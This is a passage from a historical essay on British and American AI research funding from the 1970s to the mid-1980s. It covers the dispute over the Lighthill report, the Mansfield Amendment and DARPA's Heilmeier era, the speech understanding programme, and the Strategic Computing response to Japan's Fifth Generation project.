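Yet Sutherland was scathing about AI in Britain. He wrote that much of the basic work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that Edinburgh's postgraduate course, the only one in the country, missed the essence of the subject. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once. He wanted the SRC to send young researchers to America, attract some Americans to Britain, provide a PDP-10 and support any really capable individual for five to seven years. Even an SRC official who disliked Lighthill's conclusions could have found a reason in this reply not to expand Edinburgh. Sutherland's criticism may have been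 fair, but he worked at the other university that wanted new hardware.

Michie attacked how Lighthill had conducted the review. Lighthill listed about fifty sources, but he had only read the work of the leading Americans among them, including McCarthy and Minsky, and had not asked for their opinions. He had also visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot experiments. Michie compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel. He argued that the theory of aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds, and that the tunnels are there to test the theory. He hoped for an equivalent theory of intelligence, but conceded that it was still primitive.

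Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He argued that several of the techniques AI researchers took credit for had originated elsewhere, including in machine translation, which had failed as a technology but not as an intellectual activity. He thought "artificial intelligence" was too vague a label for any funding policy, and that it would be equally disastrous for the SRC to refuse everything that carried the label or to give it privileged access to money.

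Longuet-Higgins is harder to place. Bushell puts him firmly on Lighthill's side, and he did accept that AI's main scientific value lay in what it could teach people about the mind. In his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for this study. But he thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's physical structure and too little to its "software", and he sympathised with Sutherland's defence of basic research. He expressed no sympathy for Michie's department, and he dismissed the official arguments for making machine intelligence a priority.

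### McCarthy's review and the television debate

American researchers soon became involved. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten others wrote to Flowers, and a colleague of Nilsson's wrote separately in June. McCarthy reviewed the report for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he argued that Lighthill's categories left out what should be the field's main scientific activity, studying how to represent information and solve problems. For example, playing chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. A reviewer who overlooked this research was bound to conclude that AI had no aims of its own.

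McCarthy also questioned the comparison with automatic landing. He argued that ordinary engineering was enough to land an aircraft on a clear, straight runway with radio guidance, but that a machine would need AI to find a dirt strip without radio help and avoid the cows and potholes on it. He agreed with Sutherland that the combinatorial explosion was already well known, and he saw no way to set a date after which AI should count as a disappointment if it had not produced master-level chess.

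McCarthy also criticised his own field. He wrote that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked. Others, he said, invented a general scheme, believed it could handle any problem, and published predictions that turned out to be wrong. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far. He and Lighthill disagreed less about the results than the tone of their dispute implies. They differed mainly on whether the results justified further basic research.

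In June 1973 the BBC staged a debate at the Royal Institution in London, with Lighthill on one side and Michie, McCarthy and Gregory on the other, as the University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV* page records. The debate was titled "The general purpose robot is a mirage". Gregory had left the Edinburgh department three years earlier but still took Michie's side, which suggests that the controversy was not wholly an extension of the quarrel there.

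### Agar's reinterpretation and Haigh's stronger claim

Agar went through Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library. He argues that the SRC gave an early steer to a report it presented as independent. Bushell, who draws on Agar's work, calls the steer quite strong and links it to the SRC's worries about the cost of American computers.

Some details seem to support this view. In February 1972 Lighthill wrote to Alan Cook, who was about to leave Edinburgh for a professorship at Cambridge, and Agar thinks Cook's briefing may have been particularly frank because he was leaving. Flowers was to chair a group that included Lighthill, Needham and Sutherland. Its other members came from Cambridge, London and Essex, and nobody in the group came from Edinburgh.

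But Agar also argues that Lighthill meant what he wrote. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He once delayed a major paper on noise from moving air for sixteen months to rewrite it for the designers of aircraft engines, and he founded an institute to promote applied mathematics. He was therefore likely to be suspicious of robots that stacked blocks, even without a hint from Flowers. This makes a crude conspiracy less likely, but the SRC could still have got the answer it wanted by choosing a reviewer who sincerely held that view.

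The principle also doesn't fully explain the verdict. Michie's projects had industrial aims, and Agar wonders whether Lighthill did not know this or chose to set it aside. Lighthill's three categories may even have come from Michie. In a report to the SRC in the mid-1960s, Michie had drawn the field as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill's picture is so similar that he must have borrowed it from Michie, directly or indirectly.

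Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, where he argues that the report was meant to justify taking money away from Edinburgh. The best evidence for this is a November 1982 letter from Lighthill to John Kingman, which Agar quotes. Lighthill said that the atmosphere after his report had let the university arrange for AI to continue very satisfactorily "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

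### What came before July 1972 and what came after

Haigh is right only if the SRC already wanted to withdraw Edinburgh's money by about September 1971, when Flowers approached Lighthill. The events before that date support the weaker claim that Flowers had good reason to want an argument against spending more. The department had lost its chairman, its remaining groups were quarrelling, and it was asking for an expensive computer. Refusing that request would have been a smaller step than cancelling existing grants.

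The SRC's own long-range panel on computing research, made up of computer professionals, gave the opposite advice in 1972, recommending special encouragement for machine intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with a settled plan across the whole organisation to run the subject down. It seems likelier that Flowers, as chairman, doubted his specialists and wanted a second opinion to set against theirs.

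The published text would have been of little use in making a case against Edinburgh. Lighthill left out all his comments on British research and made no costed recommendations, and the SRC printed Michie's plea for a PDP-10 in the same volume. Lighthill also argued for open disagreement. He wrote that where military agencies paid for AI, scientists tended to avoid disagreeing in public in the hope of a larger total budget, and that a poorer country like Britain could not afford that.

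The SRC, however, had seen a fuller version of the survey than the public did. In his reply, written in August 1972, Sutherland objects to a statement that one group at Edinburgh was studying the nervous system, which does not appear in the printed survey. The group was presumably Longuet-Higgins's. If so, the full version divided the Edinburgh researchers into those whose work Lighthill approved of and those whose work he did not, and this division largely matched the sides in their own quarrel. Michie obtained part of what Flowers had submitted to the SRC, so he may have known this when he replied.

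Edinburgh then seems to have reorganised its AI work rather than closed it. Tate lists a School of Artificial Intelligence in 1973 and 1974, and a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, which Michie ran, from 1973 to 1977. A Department of Artificial Intelligence replaced the School in 1974 and lasted until 1998, when the university merged it into a larger body. Michie's papers at the British Library include notes on the School's "history and problems" for a committee of the University Court, the university's governing body. So the university was making its own decisions about a conflict that began before Lighthill's report.

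Lighthill's 1982 letter is also consistent with this view. In it, he credited his report with helping the university and said that Michael Swann, its former principal, had shared his view of the outcome. Lighthill had also thanked Swann, among others, in 1972. Edinburgh's managers may therefore have wanted the change at least as much as the SRC did. But Lighthill was defending his report ten years later, to someone who had sent him a new review of the field, and his satisfaction with the result does not prove what Flowers intended.

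Agar's claim that the report was steered is therefore better supported than Haigh's claim about its purpose. The SRC probably wanted help resisting an expensive request. There is less evidence that it had already decided to stop funding Edinburgh's research, and the department's survival is evidence against this.

### What British AI lost

AI research continued in Britain after the Lighthill report, although the popular story is that the report ended it. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, describes "the complete dismantling of AI research in England", but its next sentence lists Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex as universities where the research continued, and the last two are in England. Longuet-Higgins, one of the most prominent researchers, moved to Sussex in 1974 and worked there on computer vision, so he stayed in the country and in essentially the same subject. He could call his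 work cognitive science, which Lighthill had approved in principle.

British AI research still suffered. According to the overview published with the online edition of the report, Lighthill caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the SRC, which lasted almost a decade. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly. Michie lost the most, going from leading the country's best-known AI department to running a small unit that closed after four years. The dates of departments are better evidence of which groups survived than of how much money they had, but Edinburgh does not seem to have prospered. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and called for a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, so this recommendation did not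 come from an old opponent of the report. That autumn the research council, by then renamed, took up AI again as a major activity, which became part of the Alvey programme.

Lighthill predicted that robot-building would go on disappointing people over the next 25 years and lose prestige, and that a fall in funding would follow. But he was writing for the SRC, the main public funder of this research, and he acknowledged that its decisions could shape the future of AI in Britain. The SRC could cause the fall in funding by believing his forecast, so the shortage of money after 1973 is not independent evidence that he had judged the science correctly.

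## The view that defence research policy caused the American cuts

American AI laboratories came under pressure soon after Michie's did, and Lighthill's report may have been one reason. According to the National Research Council, the report led the Department of Defense to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, and the panel raised some of the same doubts. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later directed IPTO, said in 1988 that the report "didn't affect this country".

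Another explanation is that Congress and the Pentagon decided during the Vietnam War that military money should pay for military research, and applied this rule to every field. On this view, AI researchers mistook the change for a judgement on their subject because DARPA paid for most American AI. Officials did not have to believe that AI was failing, or have any opinion about when human-level AI would arrive. If this is right, AI funding should have first come under pressure when the rules changed, and other research without an obvious military use should have suffered too.

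### The Mansfield Amendment

The best-known of these rules is the Mansfield Amendment, named after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic Senate majority leader. Congress adopted it amid public concern about the military's influence over university science. It is section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorised military procurement and research for fiscal year 1970. The amendment barred the Pentagon from using money authorised by the act for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

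Much AI research would have had difficulty passing this test. A program that proves mathematical theorems might one day help a commander to plan, but the connection is indirect, and nobody could name a specific operation it would serve. However, the rule applied only to money authorised by that act. The act authorised about $7.2 billion for research, including $450 million for the defence agencies, the group that included DARPA.

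Congress wrote a different rule for the following year, in section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970).

| | November 1969 | October 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection required | "direct and apparent" | "potential" |
| Connection to what | A specific military function or operation | A military function or operation |
| Who judges | Not stated | The Secretary of Defense |
| Money covered | Funds authorised by that act | Defence funds authorised by that or any other act |

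The new rule covered more money but was far easier to satisfy. It required only that the Secretary of Defense think the research had a potential military use, and almost any research on computers does. In section 205, Congress also gave its opinion that basic research needed more government support and that a larger share of that support should come through the NSF, but the section provided no money.

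Congress passed the strict version of the amendment in November 1969 and replaced it less than a year later, so the law itself is a poor explanation for the cuts to AI in 1974 or 1975. DARPA even began a large AI programme on speech in 1971. Some accounts date the amendment to 1973, just before DARPA's cuts, but the two acts show that this is wrong.

The amendment seems to have had a more lasting effect on how officials justified research. The National Research Council found that some military support for basic research fell quickly, that several of the Pentagon's basic computer science programmes moved to the NSF, and that IPTO's directors now had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military. That standard is much closer to the 1969 wording than to the 1970 wording, which suggests that officials kept acting as though the strict rule applied.

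An administrative change had a similar effect. Lawrence Roberts, who became IPTO's director in 1969, gave AI a formal programme and its own line in the budget. Officials and members of Congress could now see what the field cost and ask what it was for, and some members questioned research on games such as chess and checkers. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, but DARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results.

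*Creating the Needed Interface*, Telepolis' history of IPTO, quotes an account of one proposal that researchers had to restructure completely to include milestones. Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". According to the same history, a plan by Licklider for research on management information, which was not an AI project, also failed because of Congress's new mood.

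### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier became DARPA's director in January 1975. He had invented the liquid-crystal display at the electronics company RCA and then overseen electronics and computing research at the Pentagon. In *DARPA Director George Heilmeier* (2007), an interview about his time at the agency, he recalled that some of his predecessors had stopped reading DARPA orders, the documents a director signs to release money for a project, but that he read and commented on every one.

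He and his staff also agreed on a set of questions they called "the Catechism". Researchers had to explain, without jargon, what they were trying to do, how people did it at the time, and what the limits of those methods were. They had to say what was new in their approach and why they thought it could succeed. They also had to say what difference complete success would make to national security, what the risks were and how they would reduce them, how long the work would take, what it would cost, and what the "midterm and final exams" would be.

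None of these questions is specific to AI, which fits the view that DARPA was applying a general policy. But they were harder for AI researchers than for most applicants. Applicants had to explain why their approach could succeed, which required a feasibility judgement, and how long it would take, which required a timeline forecast. An engineer improving a radar could do both, but a researcher trying to find out how intelligence works could not honestly say how long it would take, and had reason to fear that admitting this would get the proposal rejected.

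In the interview, Heilmeier said that DARPA was paying for some fine AI research and some that would take a very long time. He complained that the laboratories wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress and expected money without submitting proposals. He therefore gave them two problems. One was to identify a Morse code operator from the way he tapped the key. The other was to pick out submarines from the wavy lines that underwater microphones produced on paper, as a few Navy experts could do by eye. In return, he said, DARPA would continue to fund basic research.

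Heilmeier also needed to show Congress that AI research was useful. He recalled that he had to fight for every dollar because many members wanted to reduce defence spending, and some preferred to move money from research to weapons already in development or production. He could cite the Morse and submarine projects as examples of useful AI research.

### What Licklider reported at the time

Heilmeier was speaking more than thirty years later, so a better record of what he asked for is a message that Licklider, by then back in charge of IPTO, sent to the heads of the AI laboratories on 2 April 1975. The SAILDART archive preserves the text.

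According to Licklider, DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over more than ten years, and it was natural for a new director to ask what national defence had gained. Most people who heard the question answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO's staff pointed to time-sharing, programming techniques from AI, and programs such as DENDRAL that matched human experts in narrow fields. But Licklider thought Pentagon administrators really wanted to know "where are the intelligent weapon systems?"

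Heilmeier's instructions had become specific by the time Licklider finished writing. DARPA wanted to stop funding AI as open-ended research and use most of the work to test whether the field could already meet real defence needs. It also wanted the NSF or another agency to take over basic research, or at least pay a larger share of it. During this change, some contracts would be extended by perhaps only six months. The total budget for AI and related systems would stay level for the time being, but it now had to pay for applications as well, so basic research could lose a good deal of money even without a cut in the total.

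The message supports parts of Heilmeier's later account. Morse code and sonar were both on his 1975 list, although the Morse problem then was to read a signal through noise and other signals rather than to identify the operator. But his promise to keep funding basic research sounds more generous in the interview than it did at the time.

His complaint about missing proposals also conflicts with McCarthy's recollection. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), McCarthy remembered submitting "rather detailed" proposals to DARPA, which never gave him all the money he asked for but also never tried to influence how he spent it. He liked being able to "get the money by mail order". Both men may have been describing the same arrangement, since a laboratory could send in a long proposal every few years and still have little to report in between.

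The message is harder to reconcile with Moravec's story that DARPA officials wanted to teach researchers a lesson for exaggerating. Heilmeier's objections, which Licklider listed at length, concerned the lack of military results and military customers. Licklider did not mention extravagant promises. He may have left them out from tact, since he was writing to the people who had made them and he wanted their help. But he was frank about much else, including his fear that Heilmeier would replace him with someone strongly committed to applications.

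### How researchers argued back

McCarthy had been preparing a defence of DARPA's support for AI since before Heilmeier arrived. In notes for that defence, McCarthy (1972) would say only that human-level AI would take "between five years and five hundred years", because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. He thought the field might need just one stroke of genius or a long series of discoveries. He asked DARPA to think of AI as a long-term science like physics or chemistry.

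McCarthy (1973) made the fuller argument in a memorandum of May 1973, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He warned that any funding policy that ignored the state of the science would end in disappointment. He was sure that machines would eventually perform any intellectual task that people can, because he regarded intelligence as a mechanism and thought that people could understand any mechanism and program it. But he admitted that the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years, and that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme with a good chance of producing it by a given date. He compared the difficulty to that of designing an artificial animal from DNA.

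McCarthy also conceded that much current work was misdirected and that progress in theory had been "disappointingly slow", though no slower than in genetics before the discovery of DNA's structure. He wanted scientists to settle among themselves which work was misdirected, rather than have DARPA decide. On computer vision, he thought no one could promise that a programme to match human sight would succeed, but that useful vision systems for industry, cars and the military were probably within reach.

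This answered the feasibility question well, because it separated the goals DARPA could schedule from those it could not. It also gave a sceptical official a reason to pay only for the first kind. In a draft report that August, *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense*, McCarthy (1973) went further to meet the Pentagon's wishes and offered "milestone goals" for military applications. He also admitted that researchers had struggled to turn their early successes with particular tasks into general principles.

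Letters from February 1975 show how this worked in practice. On 17 February, McCarthy (1975) told Licklider that there seemed to be "quite a problem" with IPTO's comments on Stanford's latest proposal. He offered to open the proposal with a general account of AI and move technical arguments to appendices. Four days later, McCarthy (1975) wrote more cheerfully that all his group leaders now had a reasonably clear picture of DARPA's motives and the criteria they had to meet.

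DARPA's reply in August suggests that they had only partly understood. In SAILDART's copy, the agency told McCarthy that he had asked for too much money and that it was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". It found the changes to the vision research very helpful. DARPA favoured vision, which McCarthy had told it in 1973 was the part of AI where useful results were within reach. It resisted the theoretical work, though he had argued for years that progress on the main problem depended on theory.

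### Speech Understanding Research

DARPA's speech programme is the clearest case in which researchers accepted numerical targets, could reasonably claim to have met them, and still lost their funding. Roberts started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also led ALPAC. Roberts recalled Pierce saying that a computer could never understand human speech.

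In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Bill Woods of Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), one of the contractors, described how DARPA set the targets. DARPA asked a group of experts whether they could build a system in three years that understood 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in real time and against background noise. After a couple of days the experts said no. But they thought they had a good chance of success in five years with 1,000 words, cooperative speakers, no telephone line and, if necessary, an artificial grammar that limited what people could say. The final specification also called for the system to misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. Roberts intended to follow the first five years with another five.

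Early experiments convinced the researchers that a machine could not recognise speech from sound alone and would also need to use vocabulary, grammar and subject matter. People who read spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in speech, got about a quarter of the individual sounds wrong, even when they could name several possibilities. In a second experiment, a computer found words that matched their partial descriptions, and they chose the ones that made sense together. They identified 96 per cent of the words correctly, and nearly all the errors were confusions between "a" and "the".

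This led to the combinatorial explosion that had worried Lighthill. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe a machine that cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so must consider four versions of a three-word phrase. Ten such uncertain words would produce 1,024 versions. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II used separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and grammar. Each program recorded its guesses in a shared database called a blackboard, where other programs could build on them, and the system worked on the most promising combinations first.

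Carnegie Mellon's other system, Harpy, was simpler. Its designers combined ideas from two earlier programs, Hearsay-I and Dragon, as the thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system* explains. They stored Harpy's knowledge in a single network, in which each path was a sequence it could recognise. As the sound came in, Harpy followed the few best paths at once and dropped the others.

The systems reached their final form in the autumn of 1976.

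| System | Developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | Misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | Understood about 90 per cent of sentences, but ran 2 to 20 times more slowly than Harpy |
| HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") | BBN | Understood about half of sentences, with a vocabulary of over 1,000 words |
| Joint system | Stanford Research Institute and System Development Corporation | Never completed the final test |

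Harpy's supporters had a strong case. It had the required vocabulary, made half the permitted number of errors, worked for both men and women, and ran about ten times faster than its designers had expected. But according to the National Research Council, DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed at the start on how to test the systems, and some of the agency's managers believed the programme had failed.

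A restrictive grammar makes a machine's task far easier, even if the vocabulary stays the same size. If any of 1,000 words can fill each position in a five-word sentence, there are 1,000 trillion possible sentences. If the grammar allows only 30 words at each position, there are about 24 million. Harpy answered requests to find documents, while HWIM handled questions about a travel budget in a rather general form of English. Their scores therefore do not show which system was better, and Harpy's 5 per cent error rate is little guide to how it would have coped with ordinary conversation. But the experts had explicitly allowed an artificial grammar in the original targets, so it was unfair to hold one against Harpy afterwards.

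DARPA never funded the second five years. Licklider said in 1988 that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that many people felt it was ahead of its time. His account would make the decision a judgement of feasibility, but he gave it in hindsight, and records from before the final tests suggest the reasons were money and military demand.

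In his message of April 1975, Licklider reported that the front office had criticised the speech programme because no military service had agreed to take over the results. Heilmeier had shown little enthusiasm for it and had only just added speech to his list of useful projects, on condition that the military had a clear use for it. That November, Major Carlstrom of IPTO told the workshop that funding was "reaching a very strained point" and that DARPA would probably find it hard to keep spending at the same level. He was deeply concerned about what would happen when the programme ended the following year.

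Carlstrom gave this warning about ten months before the final tests, so the dispute over Harpy's score can't have caused the shortage of money, though a more impressive machine might still have persuaded DARPA to find more. His remarks are good evidence that the programme was in trouble regardless of the test results, but they don't prove that DARPA had already decided against a successor. The research was not a dead end, since the leading commercial speech program of the late 1990s descended from Dragon. When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, it agreed on the tests with researchers in advance.

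### Whether policy explains the treatment of AI

AI seems to have had a harder time than other computing research, and it is fair to object that officials had no obvious reason to single it out if they were only enforcing a general rule about military relevance. DARPA asked what it had gained from the $50 million it spent on AI in particular, and Licklider listed AI among the fields that Heilmeier wanted to redirect.

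According to Licklider's message, Heilmeier was also not fully convinced by packet communications, the method of sending data in small blocks on which the internet now depends. He wanted software research to produce results in the short term, and Licklider expected trouble for a speculative project on computer memory. But a new programme on "intelligent terminals", which was officially in the same budget category as AI, escaped the pressure because its planners had made its applications clear. The pressure therefore depended more on a project's usefulness than on whether it counted as AI. The AI laboratories were especially exposed because they had received a lot of money for a long time and most of their research was basic.

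This argument is a strong defence of the policy view, but it places the cause in the Pentagon rather than Congress. Since 1970 the law had required only a potential military use, a standard AI could easily meet. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a study of later DARPA projects, treats Heilmeier's term as the first prominent period in which the agency interpreted military usefulness narrowly. It attributes such periods to war, tight budgets or the preferences of individual directors. Congress contributed by putting pressure on defence spending, and DARPA's officials were already asking for more practical results before 1975. But another director could have run the agency differently under the same law.

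The policy also depended on judgements about AI more than its defenders acknowledge. Officials cannot tell whether research is relevant to defence without some idea of what it will produce and when. Heilmeier wanted to know what the technology could do "now, not 20 years from now", and he believed that some of the laboratories' work would take a very long time. If he had expected the research on formal reasoning to give commanders a capable planning machine by 1980, he could have approved it under the same rules. He did not say that human-level AI was impossible, and he does not seem to have relied on any forecast of it.

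## The view that foreign rivalry opens the budget

In 1975 DARPA's director wanted to know what AI could do for the military straight away. In 1983 the agency persuaded Congress to start funding Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to build machines that would see, understand speech, plan and reason. Nobody had come close to human-level AI in the meantime, but Japan had announced its own ten-year programme in October 1981.

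According to the rivalry view, governments spend more on AI when another country seems to be ahead or about to be. Officials still collect forecasts and draw up milestones, but mainly because a programme with dates and products is easier to win support for. Broken promises and defence policy may explain why funding stopped, but not why it resumed. If rivalry explains the recovery, funding should come soon after a rival's announcement, in several countries at once, and even from officials who think little of the rival's plans. Events from 1981 to 1985 fit this pattern quite well.

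### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) called its programme the Fifth Generation. Engineers had built the first four generations of computers from, in turn, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips that held a whole processor. MITI wanted the next generation to converse in ordinary language, translate between languages and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the American response, describes the goal as machines capable of human intelligence. DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman saw many but not all of the agency's records.

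The institute that ran the Japanese project from 1982 relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Given the rule that every ship in Kobe is delayed and the fact that a certain ship is in Kobe, the machine works out that this ship is delayed, which counts as one inference. In 1983, such machines could make about 10,000 inferences a second. The Japanese engineers wanted at least 100 million and hoped to reach that by running many processors at once.

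Japan's government spent a little over ¥50 billion on the Fifth Generation project, which ended in the early 1990s. That is between $200 million and $450 million, depending on whether one uses the exchange rate of the early 1980s or the early 1990s. Strategic Computing, the American response, cost about $1 billion over roughly the same years, at least twice as much. Yet in 1982 Robert Kahn, the director of DARPA's computing office IPTO, believed that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology.

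### How the Japanese plan reached Congress

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University did more than anyone to publicise the Japanese project in America. He had helped to create DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill admired, and was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's reasoning in one narrow field. After visiting Japan he wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that the Japanese were about to take over a technology invented in the United States. He also told a House committee, in June 1983 according to the blog post *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019), that the era of reasoning machines was "inevitable" and "the manifest destiny of computing". He did not say when that era would arrive, so the forecast could never be shown to have failed.

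Feigenbaum had a stake in the advice he gave Congress. DARPA had long paid for his research, and he recommended the agency as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan. Two companies he had helped found, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won contracts under Strategic Computing. Other computer scientists mocked him as "chicken little".

Roland and Shiman attribute much of the alarm in Congress to Feigenbaum's book, but it had other causes too. In April 1983, before Feigenbaum testified, Anthony Battista, a House Armed Services Committee staff member, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Battista pointed to what Japanese firms had already done to the American car industry and were starting to do in microelectronics. People who had seen this could fear that computers would be next without having an opinion about AI.

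### Kahn's technology and Cooper's applications

Within DARPA, the idea of a large new programme came from Kahn, who had helped design the internet's protocols. He thought that microelectronics, computers with many processors, and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He wanted to fund all three and let the uses emerge. He said that asking for the applications in advance was like asking Lewis and Clark, the explorers of the American West, to describe what they would find. His article *A new generation in computing* (1983) outlines uses in offices, education, health care and retailing as well as in aerospace and industry.

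In his first proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He justified this sum by citing competition with Japan, and called AI "the last bastion" of American leadership in computing. He listed some possible military uses, such as a pilot's assistant, but left most of them to a later programme.

Cooper had run a NASA space centre before he took over DARPA in July 1981. He liked the idea but doubted he could sell it in this form. The members of Congress and aides he consulted were friendly, but said a request for hundreds of millions of dollars needed a clear, hard-hitting case. He therefore wanted products that generals and politicians could picture and, like Heilmeier before him, a way to measure progress. In May 1983 Kahn wrote a second version with three applications: a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned underwater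 vehicle. He allotted them only $130.5 million of the $689 million planned for the first phase. He also replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main rival.

Cooper was still not satisfied. When Kahn went into hospital that September, Cooper told Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined IPTO from Xerox, to rewrite the plan. She and a small team started over. In her version, the applications would "pull" the technology along. A robot vehicle would need vision, vision would need faster computers, and faster computers would need better chips. Kahn had expected progress to start with the chips and lead to uses nobody could yet describe.

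The underwater vehicle now became a land vehicle, an odd choice on technical grounds. In July a group of Pentagon advisers had agreed that land was the hardest environment for such a machine, because it would constantly risk hitting a tree or rock or going into a ditch, according to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983). But the change gave the plan one application for each service: the land vehicle for the Army, the pilot's associate for the Air Force and battle management for the Navy. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), gives the involvement of all three services as one reason for selecting these applications. The need for support may therefore have made the technical task harder, although DARPA also wanted applications that would stretch the technology, as driving across country certainly would.

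### How DARPA drew up its time lines

Conway's draft had no dates, and Cooper wanted them. Kahn found the draft "punchy" but "inflammatory", and agreed to supply time lines only if the plan named no author. He asked experts around the country, most of them researchers DARPA already funded, where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money. They were to be ambitious but realistic. The planners put the answers on charts that ran from 1984 to 1993, and scheduled each result to be ready when another part of the programme needed it.

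This was a poor way to find out how long the work would take. The experts stood to receive the money, and they were asked on the assumption that they would get it. The charts also give dates without probabilities, so a reader cannot tell a safe prediction from a hopeful one.

The plan was specific about what the applications would do and how much computing they would need.

| Application | What it would do | Computing needed, by DARPA's estimate |
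|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Travel up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, identify targets and report back | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second; 10–100 billion instructions a second for vision |
| Pilot's associate | Take over routine tasks, detect faults early and talk with the pilot | Several thousand rules just to monitor the basic flight systems, at perhaps 100 times the speed then possible |
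| Naval battle management | Suggest what the enemy intends, simulate possible responses and write the operation plan | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

DARPA also set dates for some of the underlying technology. It wanted a computer for processing signals such as radar to perform a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade. It wanted expert systems to simulate 100 seconds of events in 20 seconds by 1993.

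Existing machines fell far short of these requirements. Typical expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 rules a second. The most powerful conventional computers executed 30 to 40 million instructions a second, so the land vehicle's vision needed a computer 250 to 3,300 times as fast. If conventional computers doubled in speed every two years, they would be 32 times as fast after ten years, and even a 250-fold increase would take about 16 years. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

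DARPA hoped to close the gap with parallel machines, in which many processors share the work. Kahn had already explained in his May version why this would be difficult for AI. A programmer can divide a scientific calculation among processors in advance because its structure is regular, but a reasoning program decides each step as it runs, so it has to divide the work then too.

The officials knew how uncertain the dates were. In a July draft they admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". The published plan states that its charts are not a closed "PERT" system, a reference to the method the Navy had used to manage the Polaris missile submarine programme. It also leaves the budgets for 1987 and 1988 to be settled according to progress. But a member of Congress who looked only at the charts would have seen what looked like a firm schedule.

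None of the dates was a forecast of human-level AI. DARPA promised "human-like" abilities for particular tasks. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. By that estimate, even the machine DARPA wanted by 1990, which was to perform a trillion operations a second, would have been a million times slower than the brain.

### What Congress heard and what it paid

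Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to judge the Fifth Generation for themselves. They concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told the historians, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress and had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it. He was speaking after the effort had succeeded and may have exaggerated his own cunning. But officials rarely admit to promoting a programme by citing a threat they did not believe in, and no other evidence supports the rivalry view so directly.

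The order of events also supports this view. By April 1983 Cooper was asking for $50 million for fiscal year 1984, and that month Battista recommended "a substantially higher" amount. DARPA did not finish the plan with the time lines until 28 October, and President Reagan signed the defence appropriation that included the programme on 8 December. Battista therefore wanted to spend more six months before the milestones existed, though they may have reassured others in Congress.

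DARPA's plan divided the money for the first three years as follows.

| $ million, by fiscal year | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base (AI, computers and chips) | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure (networks, research machines, chip-making services) | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

In 1984 the programme had a budget of $49.1 million, almost exactly what DARPA had planned. For 1985 the Pentagon asked for the full $95 million. This was still only a request in March 1984, although the headline of a trade newspaper article reproduced in Newman (1984), *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, said the programme was "to get" the money. By 1985 DARPA had spent about $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

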